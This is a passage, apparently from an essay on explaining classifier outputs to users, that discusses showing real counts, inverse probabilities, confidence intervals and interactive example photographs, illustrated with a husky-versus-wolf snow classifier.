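The case for showing counts is an inference from medical and other word problems, as the zebra and scene experiments did not compare counts with percentages. If a program shows counts, they should be the real ones. "100 of every 100 photographs with a sledge" is easy to read, but it hides that there were only three such photographs. A probability from a fitted model has no real count behind it, so "about 79 of every 100" should come with a note that it is an estimate.

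People often mistake a conditional probability for its inverse, so it seems sensible to show the two side by side, with the group named first in each sentence. This gives readers twice as many numbers, though. It is also an inference, because the experiments on natural frequencies did not test whether showing both prevents the confusion.

There is even less evidence on intervals. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage point out that intervals can be calculated from absolute counts, because these contain the sample size, but they tested only single estimates. For the two answers about snow, the 95 per cent Wilson intervals are 83 to 94 per cent (90 of 100) and 43 to 57 per cent (90 of 180). An interval would warn users about the three sledges if they know how to read it.

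Of these four elements, researchers have tested only example inputs in explanations of a classifier. In their scene experiment, Ramaswamy and colleagues found no clear difference between example pictures and lists of concepts. But the examples replaced the concepts, so the experiment doesn't show whether examples help people read a probability.

Evidence from another field suggests that letting users handle the examples could help. In *Interactivity Fosters Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, people reasoned better about statistical problems when they could move a pack of cards around, whether the problem gave natural frequencies or probabilities. A comparable tool would let users sort the 100 snowy photographs by label, and then sort the 180 photographs labelled wolf by whether they show snow. If there is room for only ten snowy photographs, one should be labelled husky, because ten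 wolves would make the rule seem to have no exceptions.
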